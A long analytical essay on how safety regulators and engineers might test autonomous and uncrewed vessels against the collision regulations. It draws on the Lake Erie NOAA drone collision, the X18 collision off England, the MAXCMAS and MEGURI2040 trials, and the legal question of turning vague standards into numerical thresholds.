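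The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in findings published on 27 October 2026 that the drone was too hard to perceive for the area where NOAA was using it. Only about a foot of hull showed above the water, in waves of about three feet. The fibreglass hull would have returned little radar echo, and the drone had no horn or other sound signal. The board also found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient. The drone's poor visibility and the weak monitoring together left it effectively without a proper lookout.

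Accounts differ on whether AIS would have revealed the drone's position. The Maritime Executive writes that it would have, while Schuler reports that the AIS equipment typical of pleasure boats in the area was unlikely to detect the drone. The yacht had no AIS in use, so AIS could not have helped it.

At 20 knots the yacht covered about 10 metres every second. If the drone's one-foot hull became visible among three-foot waves at 100 metres, the yacht's operator had about 10 seconds to notice it, recognise it and turn. If the cameras had been on and the pilot ashore had noticed the yacht half a mile away, the pilot would have had about 90 seconds. Even after taking 45 seconds to react, the pilot could have moved the drone about 46 metres at only 2 knots, which is several times the yacht's width. So an attentive pilot might have prevented the collision without any collision-avoidance software.

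### What a score of its manoeuvres would miss

The methods for scoring encounters use the two vessels' tracks. Here the tracks would show that the drone stayed near its position and the yacht ran into it. A well-designed safety score would fall to zero, but it would not show whether the drone detected the yacht and responded badly or never detected it. The first failure would require better avoidance software, while the second would require working cameras and a person or system to monitor them.

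A track also does not show how visible the drone was to other people. The COLREGs depend on vessels perceiving each other, but most of the tests covered so far examine only what own ship detects. Few simulators would represent a target whose operator cannot see own ship. A drone could therefore pass thousands of simulated encounters in which the other vessel keeps clear, even though at sea that vessel would hold its course because nobody aboard knew the drone was there.

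Testers could measure the drone's visibility by putting it in three-foot waves, having ordinary boaters approach from different directions without knowing where it is, and recording the distance at which each one notices it. A safety crew would be ready to stop the run. If a boater at 20 knots needs 30 seconds to notice, decide and turn, the drone must be reliably visible at more than 300 metres. A drone that fails this test needs a taller mast, brighter colours, a radar reflector or a work area with less boat traffic.

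The case did not test whether a camera can legally keep a lookout, because the cameras were off.

### Six recommendations and the Coast Guard

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Swanson lists all six.

| Recipient | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance; put those standards into federal regulations |
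| NOAA | Require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate; test whether other boaters can detect them; match remote monitoring to each vessel's real autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac Systems, the manufacturer | Redesign the SP-48 to make it more visible, as far as practicable |

The recommendation on monitoring may be the most widely useful. A vessel that avoids traffic by itself in open water might need only occasional attention, but one that cannot needs someone watching continuously. The attention a vessel needs can also vary with its mode.

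No Coast Guard reply to the recommendations appears to be public. The Coast Guard began drafting a circular on best practice for uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and had a separate internal instruction in draft from July 2021. It had published neither by the time of the accident report, according to the NTSB passage that Swanson quotes.

The U.S. Coast Guard had, however, issued shorter guidance. Its *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), dated 1 June, advises Captains of the Port, the officers responsible for safety in each port area, to evaluate uncrewed operations and, where warranted, restrict them until someone has properly assessed the risks. Owners should give notice before operations begin. The Coast Guard also issued a notice in 2026 about uncrewed vessels operating near West Coast ports without prior coordination, which advance notice is meant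 to prevent.

The guidance suggests that owners describe the vessel, its sensors, the operating area, how people control it, and what happens if the radio link fails. They should also provide a "COLREGS Compliance Statement" that explains how the vessel and its operator will comply, especially on lookout, manoeuvrability, navigation and lighting. The guidance does not specify any test results to support this explanation. It also gives little attention to visibility by day. The collision happened about an hour before sunset, when the rules do not normally require lights, so a drone with perfect lighting would have been just as hard to see.

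The guidance is not binding, and it does not apply to the kind of vessel that was hit. It excludes public vessels and NOAA's small uncrewed craft, which Congress has defined by law as those no longer than 35 feet that do only ocean surveys or scientific research. The Coast Guard can still intervene over an immediate safety or security concern. But in routine operations, the safety of a drone like the SP-48 depends mainly on NOAA's own procedures, which makes the three recommendations to NOAA more important.

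Canada has gone further for small craft. In *Approaches to Autonomous Ship Regulation*, Von Ah (2025) testified to Congress for the GAO that Canadian policy requires small uncrewed ships to carry a device that broadcasts a distinct signal identifying them as autonomous. A qualified person must also be at a remote control centre at all times, operating the ship or ready to take over. The staffing requirement would address the passive monitoring on Lake Erie better than the signal, which helps only boaters who can receive it.

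### A second collision, off England

The 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was taking people to a turbine when it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed survey craft, at 12:13 on 19 September 2025. The collision happened in a wind farm 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered it. *Iceni Legend* returned to port with water entering its bow, and none of the six people on board was hurt.

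The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch gives these facts in its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), which reaches no conclusion about the cause. The investigation is complete, but the final report is still in draft. Investigators considered the conditions, the regulations, and the two vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other.

The collision damaged *Iceni Legend*'s port bow and X18's starboard side. If *Iceni Legend* had approached from X18's starboard side in an ordinary crossing, X18 would have been the give-way vessel. But X18 was doing an underwater survey, and if that work restricted its ability to manoeuvre, *Iceni Legend* had to keep clear. X18 was too small to have to signal that status, so the crew might have had no way of knowing. The final report should establish which duty applied and whether either vessel detected the other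 in time. On Lake Erie, too, a larger boat with people aboard hit a craft under 5 metres long that was doing scientific or survey work in clear view of anyone nearby.

### How much the civilian trials measured

The British MAXCMAS project, which ran from 2015 to 2017, tried to turn the COLREGs into software. Rolls-Royce led it, and the partners included the classification society Lloyd's Register and a maritime academy. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) describes 36 trials in a bridge simulator, each against one target ship that an instructor steered. The trials covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, with good and poor sensor data and with targets that broke the rules.

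The project is one of the few to have published its method of judging compliance. Assessors used a checklist that included whether the software detected the target, chose the right rule, acted early and substantially, and returned to its route. They combined this with a weighted score based on CPA, TCPA and the vessel's track. In one head-on trial the required CPA was 2 nautical miles and the TCPA setting was 12 minutes. The later Australian test also requires a distance of 2 nautical miles for its largest ship, and its sample crossing also has a warning time of 12 minutes.

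The software handled the standard situations correctly in the first series. The developers then changed it to recognise and avoid targets that broke the rules, and it met the criteria against those targets too. A breach of one criterion counted as a failure only if the software repeated it in later experiments. This rule is sensible for development because it lets engineers correct faults. However, nobody can estimate a failure rate from the 36 trials, because the engineers revised the software between attempts at the same kinds of encounter. Even 36 independent encounters without a failure would leave an upper bound of 8 per cent on the failure rate.

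Two other MAXCMAS tests had design weaknesses. One ran large numbers of simulated encounters but changed only one variable at a time, so it could miss a failure that occurs only when the target is fast and the sensors detect it late. The other re-created historical collisions with the project's software steering every ship. In one of those accidents, a ship without a proper lookout had run over and sunk another. Replacing both crews with software that detects other ships removes the cause of the accident, so a safe result would not show how the software responds to a ship with a careless crew. Mediavilla Varas and colleagues call having the software steer every ship a major simplification.

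The project also planned six types of encounter at sea with a naval mine-hunting USV. The researchers were still choosing and testing the USV's sensors when they reported in May 2017.

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation started in 2020, has gone much further at sea, though its best-known results come from press statements and trade reports. Its 95-metre container ship *Suzaku* sailed from Tokyo to Tsumatsusaka and back between 26 February and 1 March 2022. The Nippon Foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022) calls the voyage the first successful demonstration of fully autonomous navigation in a congested sea area. The developers' press release, DFFAS Consortium's *無人運航船の実運用を模擬した実証実験実施* (2022), reports a round trip of about 790 kilometres and about 500 ship movements a day in Tokyo Bay. The system handled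 departure, open passage and docking, with a support centre ashore.

MarineLink reports that the ship sailed for 40 hours with full autonomy active 99 per cent of the time and made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg. The consortium's programme director said the ship avoided 400 to 500 vessels, according to Ship Technology.

This is far more exposure to traffic than the Navy's Overlord vessels would have had in mid-ocean, but the figures are difficult to interpret. If the outbound leg took 20 hours, the system manoeuvred about once every 11 minutes. It may have dealt properly with each ship in very heavy traffic, or it may have made a long series of small corrections, which Rule 8 discourages and Heistand and Payne's method would mark down. Readers would need the size of each turn and the distance to each ship to tell which.

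The takeover figure has the same limits as the Navy's percentages. One per cent of 40 hours is 24 minutes, which could be one long takeover in a harbour or twelve two-minute takeovers in dangerous encounters.

| Trial | Encounters | Human takeovers | Standard for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCMAS simulator, reported 2017 | 36, each with one target | No figure for the 36 trials | Assessors' checklist and a weighted score |
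| *Suzaku*, 2022 | 107 manoeuvres outbound; 400 to 500 ships | 1 per cent of the time; no number of takeovers | None in the announced figures |

Four MEGURI2040 ships may provide a more useful Japanese record. They have passed government inspection as autonomous vessels, and Japan's transport ministry will analyse their data as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026). The shipping group NYK (2026) reports that *Olympia Dream Seto* was the first to pass, in December 2025.

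Regulators already act on less evidence. A shipowner in Norway told the GAO that the maritime authority had allowed it to cut a ship's crew from five to three after successful tests and no safety incidents. Keeping three people aboard limits the risk, but the lack of incidents on one ship would be weak evidence that they could safely be removed too.

### What gets reported

Both collisions became public because a vessel was destroyed. If the yacht on Lake Erie had missed the drone by ten metres, its operator would never have known there was anything to report, and the drone's cameras would have recorded nothing.

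The first federal notice of the accident was an entry in NOAA's log of pollution incidents. NOAA (2024) recorded no pollution and noted that its coordinator heard of the collision two days afterwards. The Coast Guard was then asking for details of the drone's operations, lighting and collision-avoidance system. Under the Coast Guard's 2026 guidance, officers could ask most owners for this information before the vessel sails, but NOAA's small craft are exempt.

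Von Ah reports that Coast Guard Captains of the Port had received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024, and that they record tests and operations in the service's data systems. Officials still said they had not evaluated enough examples of the technology to fit it into existing regulations. They suggested this was because the technology was too new, companies would not share proprietary designs, and having to pay for a full crew discouraged companies from trying it.

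For trials on inspected ships, the guidance encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms, maintenance and efficiencies gained. It omits the two figures most relevant to the COLREGs, the number of encounters with other vessels and the number of takeovers by a person. Adding them would take little extra work, since the ship's computer already tracks other vessels and records takeovers.

The Coast Guard could also start with its own trials. It operated six Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026 and plans another evaluation in spring 2027. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes benefits such as live weather data for rescue crews and better information about normal traffic. Boats that record normal traffic could also record how close other vessels come to them.

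### Are they safer than crewed ships?

Crewed vessels also fail to keep a proper lookout, so the Lake Erie collision does not show that uncrewed vessels are worse at it. NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026) describes a collision between a bulk carrier and a towing vessel in the Houston Ship Channel three weeks before the drone was hit. The pilot directing the bulk carrier had been on a phone call unrelated to the ship's operation, and one of the towing vessel's crew died. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* describes an accident involving the Coast Guard, which enforces the rules. After that accident, the board urged owners of small boats to fit a radar reflector or an AIS transponder, and this advice applies equally well to drones.

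Comparing the safety of small civilian USVs with that of crewed ships requires collision rates, but nobody has published how many hours these USVs spend at sea. If they had operated for 400 vessel-years in total and had only the two collisions described here, their rate would be one collision in 200 vessel-years, the same as the illustrative rate used earlier for crewed ships. But with only two events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one collision in 1,650 vessel-years to one in 55, so the USVs' true rate could be about an eighth of the crewed ships' rate or nearly four times as high. Any unreported collisions would mean a higher rate.

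Such evidence accumulates slowly. The Coast Guard evaluated six vessels for about seven months, or about 3.5 vessel-years. Even if they had no collisions, the upper bound on their collision rate would be about one every 14 months per vessel.

More hours from small drones would not show whether autonomous merchant ships are safe either. A container ship is easier to see than a 4.8-metre research craft and far more likely to sink a vessel it hits. The closest evidence for merchant ships is *Suzaku*'s 40 hours, and even a six-month trial without a collision would be weak evidence of safety.

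## What does the case show about writing rules for machines?

More time at sea will show how often autonomous vessels collide, but it won't show whether a turn made two miles from another ship was "early" until somebody decides what "early" means. The COLREGs leave that decision to officers on the bridge and, after an accident, to judges, but an engineer who writes collision-avoidance software has to make it before the ship sails.

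### Rules, standards and doubtful cases

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation arises often.

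The collision regulations contain both rules and standards. The 112.5-degree threshold that defines overtaking is a rule in this sense, while "safe speed", "ample time" and "early and substantial" action are standards.

Careful drafting doesn't remove all doubt either. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used *open texture* to mean that general terms have both clear and doubtful cases. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may not cover a bicycle or an electric toy car, and no drafter can foresee everything that people will bring to the park. In the COLREGs, a container ship is clearly a "vessel", but a two-metre research drone may not be. Two ships on exactly opposite courses are clearly meeting head-on, but if their courses are 8 degrees from opposite, the encounter can count as head-on under one group's published formulas and cannot under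 another's.

Rules that use numbers have doubtful cases too. "Pass at least half a mile away" doesn't specify whether to measure from the hull or the antenna, or whether the limit applies to two ferries leaving the same harbour.

### What vagueness does for mariners

Vague words let one short text govern both a supertanker in mid-ocean and a yacht in a harbour mouth. They also let a court decide afterwards whether an officer did enough in the circumstances. *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the traditional framework as "objective rules interpreted through a human element".

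That interpretation can take years. On 11 February 2015 the *Ever Smart*, outbound from Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, collided with the inbound *Alexandra 1* just outside the dredged channel. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the two ships suffered more than 11.8 million dollars of damage, and the Admiralty Court held the *Ever Smart* 80 per cent liable. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed an appeal over how the crossing rules applied, disagreeing with two lower courts. That ruling came six years after the collision, but the officers had only minutes to decide how the rules applied, and software on either ship would have had no longer.

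The UK Supreme Court also said that courts must interpret the regulations in a practical, uniform way that gives clear rules to all mariners, professional or amateur. A court takes expert advice on seamanship but is not bound by it, because the meaning of the regulations is a question of law. A definition of "risk of collision" that only a computer could apply would fit badly with this approach, and a threshold copied from what most crews do might too, even if many AIS tracks support it.

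### Whoever picks the number completes the law

Software can't apply a standard whose meaning is left for a court to decide later. Under Müller and colleagues' formula for giving way, own ship must manoeuvre within a time $t_m$ and remove the risk of collision within $2t_m$. Whoever chooses $t_m$ therefore decides what "early" means. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, allowing 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre raised measured compliance with one of the rules to 98 per cent.

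Two developers interpreting the word "early" in Rule 16 may not even use the same unit. Weber and colleagues ran simulations with software from the Finnish company Wärtsilä and the developer SEAMADE. In one trial, the Wärtsilä software had a time setting of 12 minutes before the closest approach, while SEAMADE's started its crossing manoeuvre at 30 ship lengths, which is 2.7 nautical miles for a 169-metre container ship. If the ships close at 17 knots, they cover 3.4 miles in 12 minutes, so the two settings roughly agree. If they close at 28 knots, they cover 5.6 miles in that time, about twice SEAMADE's distance.

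Several parties could choose these numbers, and each has a weakness.

- *The developer* knows best how the software behaves, but benefits from a lenient limit.
- *The operator* already sets limits on crewed ships, through the minimum CPA in a master's standing orders. This works because the orders add to the COLREGs and cannot relax them.
- *A classification society* has the technical knowledge. The DNV researchers who drew circles at seven, five and two minutes have in effect drafted a numerical version of Rule 17. But shipowners pay these societies and can choose between them.
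- *The flag state* has the authority to approve the ship, but that ship will mostly meet ships from other flags.
- *The IMO* can address every flag state at once, but it works slowly.

Two ships need to use the same number for a rule if each could comply with its own number and still endanger the other. Examples are the closest point of approach (CPA) below which a risk of collision exists, the width of the head-on sector and the moment at which a stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. The same goes for priorities, such as whether giving way outranks standing on. The IMO should set these numbers and priorities, and could publish them as guidance without amending the treaty.

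Other numbers mostly concern one ship, such as its stopping distance, the range of its cameras or the extra room its owner wants. The developer and the classification society can set these, and the flag state can check them. Weber and colleagues go further and want all autonomous ships to follow the same rules and algorithms, which should reflect how professional mariners would act.

### Should the COLREGs contain numbers?

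In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), Porathe asks whether the treaty needs numbers or whether "the ordinary practice of seamen" is specific enough. The case for numbers is that programmers could implement them directly, testers could check them, and every manufacturer would use the same ones. Rule 2 shows the difficulty of doing without them. It requires mariners to follow the rules and also to depart from them when necessary, but gives no distance or time at which to depart. Porathe observes that anyone who has an accident has probably broken one half of the rule or the other.

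Deck officers strongly oppose numerical collision rules. Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 of them to compare the existing regulations with numerical versions, for traffic that includes ships with nobody aboard.

| Rule | Number offered | Officers who preferred the existing text |
|---|---|---|
| 2, departing from the rules | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 79.8% |
| 7, risk of collision | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 90.6% |
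| 8, "readily apparent" turn | At least 15 degrees | 93.3% |
| 8, "safe distance" | At least 0.5 miles | 87.9% |
| 16, "early" action | At 2 miles in open water, 1 mile in restricted water | 83.4% |
| 17, action by the stand-on vessel | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 83.4% |

The officers volunteered through professional networks and personal contacts, so they may not represent the profession. They also saw only one set of numbers, which was poorly chosen. The researchers took the 2 miles for "early" action from a guideline by the Nautical Institute, a professional body, but the guideline, as Porathe quotes it, is about passing distance and recommends a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea. A ship that waited to act until the other was 2 miles away could hardly still pass 2 miles from it.

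The numbers also conflict at higher speeds. Suppose two ships are on a collision course at right angles, each travelling at 12 knots. They are 2 miles apart seven minutes before the collision, so the give-way vessel must act a minute before the stand-on vessel has to. If one of them travels at 25 knots instead, they are still 2.8 miles apart six minutes before the collision. The stand-on vessel would then have to manoeuvre before the give-way vessel had to, which reverses the order in Rule 17.

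Better numbers could fix these faults, but many officers objected in their comments to numbers of any kind. A CPA of half a mile means something very different for a sailing boat than for a fully loaded supertanker, and its meaning also changes with weather, visibility and traffic. A table could allow for some of these differences, but it would soon become long. A fixed limit also encourages rigid compliance. A developer could tune software to pass at 0.51 miles every time, even when a careful officer would want two miles.

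Porathe also objects that precise settings may not suit mixed traffic. They might work in a crowded strait if algorithms steered every ship, but when people steer many of the ships and are less predictable, one ship's textbook manoeuvre can push it into a close encounter with another.

Porathe concludes that the treaty should stay general, because ships and training change and courts need room to interpret it, while the algorithms should be precise. That seems right about the treaty. The algorithms need numerical thresholds, which Porathe suggests deriving from AIS data for each area, but local custom can contradict the rules. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe, "We always keep out of the way of everything that moves". Software that learned from that ferry's tracks would give way when it should stand on. If it also kept learning at sea, its thresholds would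 drift after approval, and Porathe doubts that the IMO would accept such a system.

### A guideline that regulators can refine

A compromise is to leave the treaty unchanged and publish an official interpretation that computers can read. The partly ordered ranking by Lercher and colleagues is the most developed proposal. It leaves some duties unranked and gives a regulator three ways to change the ranking later.

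- *Add a missing priority*, such as putting giving way above standing on. If the addition contradicts the existing order, the method identifies the loop of priorities that causes the conflict.
- *Split a concern*, as the researchers did when they ranked duties by the vessel classes in Rule 18.
- *Put local rules on top*. A harbour's special rules could outrank the general ones, as Rule 1 of the COLREGs allows.

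Lercher and colleagues prove that all three can only narrow what counts as legal, so a regulator would need a new analysis to relax the rules.

The proof covers the ranking but not the thresholds inside each rule. If a regulator changed the CPA that creates a duty from 1 mile to half a mile, some ships would lose the duty, and the proof would not prevent this. A full guideline would therefore also need a table of values, perhaps by ship length and type of water. Müller and colleagues' formula already suits this, since a regulator could fix its structure and look up $t_m$ for each ship.

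Such a guideline would answer some of the officers' objections, because human crews would keep the existing text. It would also raise the new legal question of whether a vessel that followed the guideline and still collided has a defence. Under Rule 2, following the guideline could not be a complete defence, because following the other rules never excuses neglecting a necessary precaution.

### Safe manoeuvres that other ships can't read

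Many of the COLREGs are conventions. Turning to starboard in a head-on encounter works because the other ship does the same, and turning to port would be just as safe if both ships did it. Porathe traces the practice to 1840, when Trinity House in London required a steam vessel passing another in a narrow channel to leave it on the port side. Parliament enacted a version of this rule in 1846.

A manoeuvre can therefore leave plenty of room and still be wrong if those on the other ship misread it. Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel that began with such a misreading. A ferry from Dunkirk turned slowly to port, looking for a clearer place to cross the traffic lanes. The pilot of an approaching bulk carrier recognised it on radar and assumed it was heading for Dover as usual and would cross ahead. The pilot gave way with a series of small turns to starboard, but the ferry kept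 turning to port and the two ships collided. Larger turns by the bulk carrier might have alerted the ferry's crew, which is one reason Rule 8 calls for them.

Software could create similar confusion by making small turns too early, since it might predict a close encounter hours before an officer would. At 12 knots, a turn of 2 degrees made an hour ahead moves a ship 0.4 miles off its old track. This does no harm if the other ship's officer has not begun to assess the encounter. An officer who has will see the bearing drift slightly for no obvious reason and be unable to tell whether the vessel is giving way.

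Fog can also lead two ships to apply different rules. If an autonomous vessel's cameras can see through haze that blocks the view of the other ship's officer, the vessel may hold its course as the stand-on vessel under Rule 17 while the officer follows Rule 19, which has no stand-on vessel.

The best evidence on shared conventions comes from simulations by Weber and colleagues, in which three ships met in waters modelled on Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland in Scandinavia and the Baltic. The researchers varied the software's time setting and the size of the safety zone around each ship, and in some runs mixed the two developers' programs. Some combinations produced orderly tracks, but others produced erratic ones even in calm water with almost perfect sensor data. In an earlier project, people with different levels of experience and attitudes to risk steered ships through the same situations, and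 their tracks were orderly.

Weber and colleagues judged the tracks by eye, and the Wärtsilä program was still being developed to advise human officers. They also leave open whether the people did better because they shared an interpretation of the rules or because they adapted to each other during the encounter. Common thresholds would give autonomous vessels a shared interpretation, but adapting requires software that detects when another ship is not moving as predicted. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* provides some evidence that both are needed. In 2,000 scenarios with one other vessel, its simulated ships collided in about 3 to 4 per cent, in cases where the other vessel did not react according to the rules.

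Vessels could also announce what they are doing. In a survey by Hannaford and colleagues, 72 per cent of officers preferred a version of the rules that gives autonomous ships an identifying light. Porathe wants ships to broadcast their next waypoints as well, and reports that 11 professionals who tried this in a simulator were positive overall. That is the opinion of a small group, and the broadcasts would not help a yacht without a receiver. Testers can measure more directly whether a vessel's intentions are clear by showing officers the first few minutes of a manoeuvre and asking what the vessel will do next.

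### Roads and aircraft

Researchers have also written road-traffic rules in temporal logic, and more of the numbers in those rules can be calculated from physics. For example, the law may require a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the gap must be at least the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, which is 30 metres for a reaction time of one second. Somebody still has to choose the reaction time and allow for unequal brakes. At sea, a similar calculation gives only a bare minimum. Two ships might be physically able to clear each other by 200 metres, but navigators want far more room because they cannot be sure what the other ship will do. On a road, lane markings also settle many questions that depend on angles at sea. A country can clarify its own road law, but the collision regulations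 have to work for ships from many countries in the same water.

Designers of automated cars use *rulebooks*, which rank rules so that a car may break a less important one to satisfy a more important one. For example, it could cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Lercher and colleagues had to extend this idea to several vessels that respond to one another. A rulebook for a single car can assign a small penalty to a minor breach, but when a stand-on vessel breaks its duty to hold its course, it may invalidate a manoeuvre that the other ship has already begun and cannot quickly reverse.

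The designers of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, instead assigned penalties to outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked out the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in tables. Lercher and colleagues note that the system evaluates aircraft in pairs and combines the results by rules of thumb, so a third vehicle is a problem in the air as well as at sea. The tables are so large that other researchers have developed methods to compress them.

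Unlike ships, two aircraft equipped with ACAS X coordinate by radio so that one climbs while the other descends, and both use logic built to a common standard. ACAS X also has a narrower job, since it intervenes in the last minute or so, after air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep the aircraft apart. The COLREGs govern the whole encounter from the moment a risk of collision exists, and ships cannot escape vertically. Regulators could still copy the common standard, at least for the thresholds that ships need to share, but a mistake in it would affect every ship at once.

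### What transfers to other machines

The point about thresholds applies to almost any machine that has to follow a standard written for people. Suppose a company tells a software purchasing agent to seek approval for "large" orders. Whoever sets the limit at 5,000 dollars decides what "large" means. The company should know who set the limit and check how many orders fall just below it.

The argument for shared numbers also applies to other machines, but only to those that have to coordinate. Delivery robots from different makers need a common convention for which side to pass on, but each maker can decide how much extra braking distance to allow. If the robots share a pavement with pedestrians, testers should also find out whether pedestrians can tell what a robot is about to do.

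Other lessons depend on how slowly encounters develop at sea. Ships crossing at 12 knots may have 20 minutes between detection and closest approach, which is long enough to compare many possible tracks, exchange messages or wake a remote operator. A car may have two seconds, so its designers must make in advance most of the decisions that a ship's software or operator could make during the encounter.

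Rules written for pairs of vehicles also work best when few vehicles meet. Three ships form three pairs, and even then a ship's duty to one can contradict its duty to another. Twenty robots in a warehouse form 190 pairs, and a central controller or fixed lanes would probably work better for them than a version of the COLREGs.

Finally, courts can work out what maritime standards require because collisions are rare, expensive and worth years of litigation. If a system makes a million small decisions a day, the harm from each may be too small to bring to court, so no court would rule on what "reasonable" meant. For such a system, Kaplow's reasoning supports detailed rules written in advance. The same reasoning increasingly applies at sea, because one program may steer hundreds of ships through the same kind of crossing.
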